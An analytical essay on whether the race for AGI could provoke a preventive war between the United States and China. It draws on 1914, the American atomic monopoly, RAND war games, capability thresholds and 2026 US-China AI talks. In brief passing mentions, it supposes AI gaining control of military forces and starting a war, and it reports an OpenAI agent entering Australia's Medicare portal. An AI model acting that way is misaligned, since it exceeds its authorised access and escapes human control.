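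The yearly risk may also change over time. It falls if rivals learn to manage their crises, and rises if each crisis leaves them less willing to compromise. A state that keeps losing ground may take dangerous precautions. Rendall and colleagues think automated decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to such a state, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win.

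### Russia's recovery and the war of 1914

Japan defeated Russia in 1905, but the Russian economy and army recovered quickly, and French loans helped pay for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border faster. In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to add hundreds of thousands of men to its peacetime army by 1917. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could deploy its full strength, so improvements to Russia's railways made the plan less likely to work.

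German leaders discussed the problem long before they acted. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and said that the sooner it came, the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted to wait eighteen months, and Germany did not go to war then. The foreign secretary later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Moltke had warned him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and had urged him to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

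The assassination at Sarajevo that June gave Germany an occasion to act, and it backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia knowing that Russia might fight. Historians still dispute how much fear of Russia's rise explains that choice. Some think German leaders wanted a war before 1917, while others think they gambled that Russia would back down. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's history of major wars to support the wider claim that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

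Earlier crises also made the 1914 crisis harder to settle. In 1909 Russia gave way when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and its leaders were determined not to suffer another such humiliation. Because Russia had yielded then, Germany and Austria-Hungary could expect it to yield again in 1914, when it was in fact less willing to. This is good evidence that tension can mount over a series of crises, as the third view predicts.

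The German case is weaker evidence for Kreps's explanation, because German leaders could see Russia building up its railways and army. Moltke's argument for war depended on knowing roughly when Russia would finish. More transparency about those plans might not have reassured him, but better information about the quality of the Russian army might have, since Germany destroyed much of one Russian army at Tannenberg in the first month of the war.

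### The war the United States didn't start

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, several years before most American analysts expected. Some American officers and officials wanted to attack before Moscow could build a large arsenal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans should be proud to become "aggressors for peace", and the Truman administration disowned his remarks. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he talked to a journalist about destroying Soviet atomic sites.

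The U.S. government had already rejected preventive war in NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, although it warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might be able to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. President Eisenhower raised the question again in his 1953 letter to Dulles. By the end of 1954, his administration's formal policy was to reject preventive war.

Washington had a forecast date for the danger, as Moltke did. It also had an occasion to act, since the Korean War began in June 1950, two months before Matthews spoke. So neither factor can explain the difference between the two cases.

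The variables that Burdette and Demelash use to analyse preventive attacks on AI help explain this. As Clark quotes them, they are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

| Variable | Germany, 1914 | United States, about 1950 |
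|---|---|---|
| Expected shift | Russia's build-up due to finish in 1917 | Serious danger forecast for 1954 |
| Would force work? | Moltke thought Germany could still win | A 1949 military study doubted that atomic bombing alone would make Moscow surrender |
| Expected cost | Many leaders hoped for a short war | Soviet troops might overrun much of Western Europe |
| Was conflict inevitable? | Moltke thought so | The government hoped to deter Moscow |

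The expected shifts look similar, but the other variables favoured war much more in Germany. The United States could offset the Soviet gains by its own efforts. Its stockpile grew from fewer than 200 nuclear weapons in 1949 to more than 1,000 in 1953, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Germany expanded its army in 1913 but had trouble agreeing on how to pay for it, and it faced France as well as Russia. Less than ten years after Pearl Harbor, American officials also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant.

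Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would probably look even more destructive than a war with the Soviet Union did in 1950. That doesn't guarantee restraint. As Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. China's position might also come to resemble Germany's if it had too few advanced chips to keep up and saw no other way to make up for the loss.

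The Cold War also gives only partial support to Kreps's example. The period from 1945 to 1962 produced dangerous crises, and the war in Korea killed millions, but the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Long uncertainty seems to have made crises more likely, while fear of the damage a war would do kept them from becoming larger.

### What leaders would have to believe

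Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the absolute probability of a preventive war over AGI is low, and they reach the same conclusion in the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In both versions, they find an attack more likely if a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it wants to prevent a rival from getting one.

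Their variables suggest why this might be true, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI might use it to attack more effectively and to limit the damage from retaliation. It would also know what AGI can do, whereas a state without it might still dismiss the danger as speculation. Mueller likewise thinks a preventive attack could appeal to a state that wants to protect its lead.

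The American atomic monopoly is an obvious test, and the United States didn't attack to preserve it. A monopoly on AGI might give its owner better options than the early bombs gave Washington, but it might not last as long. If the leader and the laggard both improve every month, the laggard may reach the same capability within a year, and both governments may be unsure when the monopoly began or ended. Gradual progress would then make an attack to preserve a monopoly less likely, unless a lead of a few months let the leader pull further ahead.

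According to the paper, the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. This fits Brundage's view better than Kreps's. Clark takes the argument to mean that slow diffusion of AI through the economy and armed forces would reduce the risk, because governments would think they had time to catch up. But the risk depends on how fast leaders expect change to be, so a government that expected an intelligence explosion next year might attack even during a period of steady progress.

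Mueller, who also gives leaders' beliefs more weight than the technology, argues that a war over AI would require two things. Something about the competition would have to make leaders want to use force, and they would then have to decide that an attack was worth the consequences. He cites Japan's leaders, who in 1941 were desperate enough to start a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. He thinks Chinese leaders might be similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

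Mueller also thinks the historical evidence is strong that wars don't start by accident, which counts against both Kreps's fear of stumbling into a crisis and Brundage's flash war. The July crisis partly supports him, because German leaders chose to back Austria-Hungary after years of discussing a war with Russia. But past wars are much weaker evidence about a flash war, since no earlier government had weapons that could escalate faster than its leaders could follow. Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI gaining control of military forces and starting a war, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

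If beliefs matter most, a long wait can raise or lower the risk of war. Several years of improving AI without a military upset might persuade one government that AI is an ordinary technology and its neighbour that each advance brings a decisive weapon closer. Reassurance might not change the neighbour's mind quickly because, as Mueller warns, reputations change slowly and foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. A country that spent years racing for AI leadership would probably struggle to convince others that its intentions were peaceful.

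### What war games can show

Players in crisis exercises also disagree about what to do because they disagree about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", an exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. The players advise the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

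The players had to decide whether to believe these technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Much of their advice was about helping American companies, for example with capital investment, looser energy regulations and access to sensitive data. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

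The players' recommendations also depended on their priorities. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering Chinese progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The results are consistent with Mueller's view, since the players all received the same reports and differed mainly in how they interpreted them.

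The exercise is less useful for judging whether gradual progress leads to war, because the scenario gave the players two conspicuous events and a 12-month deadline. A government that faced small improvements every month might never hold the kind of meeting the game simulates. The players also advised only the American side. And a rare decision could easily not appear in six runs. If one group in twenty would recommend an attack, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that none of the six did.

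A better test would give some groups the whole advance at once and others the same advance in twelve equal steps, then compare how many recommended force. If the groups that saw small steps recommended force less often, that would support the idea that gradual progress makes an attack easy to postpone. It would be much weaker evidence on whether tension mounts over time, because players who cover ten imaginary years in an afternoon don't spend ten years losing ground or risk being removed from office for it.

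## Should rivals agree on a clear threshold in advance?

Two governments that can't see a natural stopping point in AI progress could agree in writing on an artificial one, such as a test result or an amount of computing power. The threshold could be fairly arbitrary, since most of Schelling's players accepted the letter R once somebody had proposed it. Each side could then hold back its own companies, knowing where the other had promised to stop, and allied governments would know when to object together.

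But the same agreement could start a war. If a rival crossed the threshold, a leader who had postponed an attack for years would have a specific change to justify attacking now.

Which effect is larger depends on how likely a country is to cross the threshold and on what everyone expects to happen then. Suppose the chance of a war over AI is 5 per cent with no threshold. With a threshold, the chance is 1 per cent if both countries stay below it and 30 per cent if either crosses it. The agreement makes war less likely only if the chance of a crossing is below about 14 per cent. If the countries agreed to respond to a crossing with inspections and talks, and this cut the risk of war after a crossing to 10 per cent, the agreement would make war less likely as long as the chance of a crossing was below about 44 per cent.

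Arms control treaties usually work in this milder way. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and nobody thought that exceeding the limit would mean war. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States responded by withholding its own data. But both countries could still destroy each other, so neither had much to fear from a breach. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might respond more forcefully.

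Measurement errors could also make a country appear to have broken the agreement when it hasn't. Suppose the limit on some test is 100 and a rival stays at 90. If each result is typically off by 20, a single test will put the rival over the limit about 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of six monthly tests will do so 89 per cent of the time. Averaging the six results cuts the chance of a false alarm to 11 per cent, but it takes half a year, during which a cheating rival could get far ahead.

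### Washington's private threshold

Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, which set off the quarrel with Global Times, assumes that AGI exists or soon will. Among other things, it recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds", and run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. At an online event, Stokes said that agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

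His options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He considers missiles and bombs the "final option", with the greatest risk of escalation. He also wants Washington to be ready to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

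A secret threshold could give Washington a clear moment to act, but it wouldn't deter China, which wouldn't know where the threshold was. It might restrain Washington, because officials who had set a demanding standard of evidence in a calm year would find it harder to attack over a doubtful report when tensions were high. While setting the standard, they might even conclude that no evidence they could realistically get would be good enough.

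CNAS divides the competition into four phases, in which both countries pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it, and finally both do. It warns that these phases might blur together if AGI emerges gradually and unobservably. A country with AGI would also have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. Washington might therefore correctly detect Chinese AGI and attack even though the balance of power had hardly changed.

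Planning in public also has drawbacks. Global Times warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a "strategic threat". It also presented Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he wanted influence, though he was describing how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons. The editorial didn't mention that the same report recommends talking to China about AGI.

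The Chinese news site Guancha complained in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank's proposal to strike Chinese data centers turned a technological hypothesis into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Its headline calls the idea extremely reckless. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, had made much the same criticism.

### Thresholds that give the owner the work

AI companies already use a different kind of agreed threshold, the if-then commitment. A developer promises that if its model gains a certain dangerous capability, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities are proposals for which capabilities should trigger these commitments. OpenAI acted on such a commitment when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

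This produced a date that everyone could see, but OpenAI was responsible for responding. Two governments could copy the arrangement by agreeing on the same threshold and response, with each promising to carry out the response at home. When an American model crossed the threshold, Washington would have to secure it, restrict its use and tell Beijing. Beijing could then check whether Washington had kept its promise before considering an attack.

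The arrangement works best for dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. It does little to stop one country from gaining a decisive advantage, because a well-guarded model is just as useful to that country's armed forces. The two governments would also have to decide what Beijing could do if Washington skipped the safeguards. If they allowed an attack, the agreement would still contain a trigger for war.

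### Doing without a threshold

Mazarr would rather rivals not agree on a clear threshold in advance. He expects AI to improve unevenly, so a country might be far ahead in one field and ordinary in another, and he thinks no single moment would allow it to dominate everyone else. He also thinks MAIM is based on a backwards reading of the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because each side could retaliate after being hit, and a standing threat to strike first would have undermined it.

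Washington would back up the mutual promise not to attack by improving its intelligence gathering and continuing to invest in AI so that it doesn't fall far behind. Above all, it would become more resilient by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI industry and preparing society to cope with AI-enabled attacks.

This plan still draws a line, but at attacks rather than at a level of AI capability. A promise never to bomb a rival's data centres is as simple as "no gas", and no one has to measure a model to see whether a state has broken it. Covert sabotage is harder to detect, and Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

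He does expect alarming events, such as somebody using AI to design a lethal pathogen or a model causing harm on its own. But he thinks few of these would come from a great power, so attacking the other country would not solve the problem. He concedes that leaders might behave differently if a single, profound threshold forced them to confront strategic defeat. A badly chosen agreement could have the same effect by singling out one of the thousand small steps.

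Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They don't try to win the race or slow it down.

The earlier example of a leader who keeps postponing an attack shows why resilience might work. Attacking would cause 100 units of losses and prevent 120, because it would stop the rival for good. If the rival had spread its computers widely enough to recover in a year, the attack would prevent only 24. Attacking would then be a mistake in any month, and a conspicuous event would change that only if it also changed these figures.

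However, resilience protects whoever is ahead. The laggard still loses its 120 units and has one less way to prevent that loss. Moving the best computers underground would also give the laggard a deadline for attacking, though spreading them gradually over many ordinary sites wouldn't.

### Reassuring the country that is behind

A threat to attack matters less if the laggard doesn't expect the leader to abuse its power. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it were able to.

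The obvious way for a government to reassure rivals that it won't dominate them is to promise so publicly, since breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. A large enough advantage might also make the damage trivial. Even a sincere government can't guarantee what its successors will do, and a rival may expect overwhelming power to change people's intentions. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to dominate others later. Some of these could start now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models behave, but others depend on technology that doesn't exist.

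There is more hope of reassuring a rival that is uncertain. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use it to threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these put the overall danger at 10 per cent. If Beijing would tolerate 8 per cent, Washington only has to lower Beijing's estimate of the last chance from 50 to 40 per cent.

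A clear threshold could undo this. If an American model crossed it and Beijing became sure that the United States would get the advantage if anyone could, the danger would jump to 20 per cent. Washington would then have to bring the last figure down to 20, just when its promises were hardest to believe. Kreps's case for transparency has the same weakness. Reassurance is therefore much more useful before the threshold is crossed than after.

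| Proposal | Does it create a marked moment? | Who is then expected to do what? |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Yes, but perhaps a secret one | Washington decides whether to sabotage, strike or steal |
| If-then commitments | Yes, and public if the developer announces it | The developer adds safeguards or pauses |
| Mazarr | Only if somebody attacks | Both governments refrain from attacking, whatever the other's AI can do |
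| Frelinger and Mueller | No | Washington keeps strengthening its AI industry and defences |
| Patell and Guest | No | Washington reassures its rivals, preferably early |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks haven't produced a threshold for AI capabilities, as far as is publicly known. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The first dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

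The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement referred to an "AI Dialogue" and an exchange "in November 2026". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it, so the American name doesn't refer to a level of capability.

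In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

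Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation". His opposition makes a binding limit on AI capabilities unlikely for now.

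A rule that a human must always be involved is as simple as "no gas", but an outsider can't easily see whether one was, or how much. An officer who approved a hundred machine recommendations an hour would have 36 seconds for each and still satisfy the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

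The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網 and the only source for the date. By early December there seemed to be no English-language report that it had taken place, so it is unclear whether officials have discussed thresholds.

The incident channel will need its own threshold, because somebody has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. This would be a good place to practise using thresholds, since crossing one only triggers a message and a mistake does little harm. The channel could still be slow. OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, and a government can't warn its rival about a breach that its own companies haven't found.
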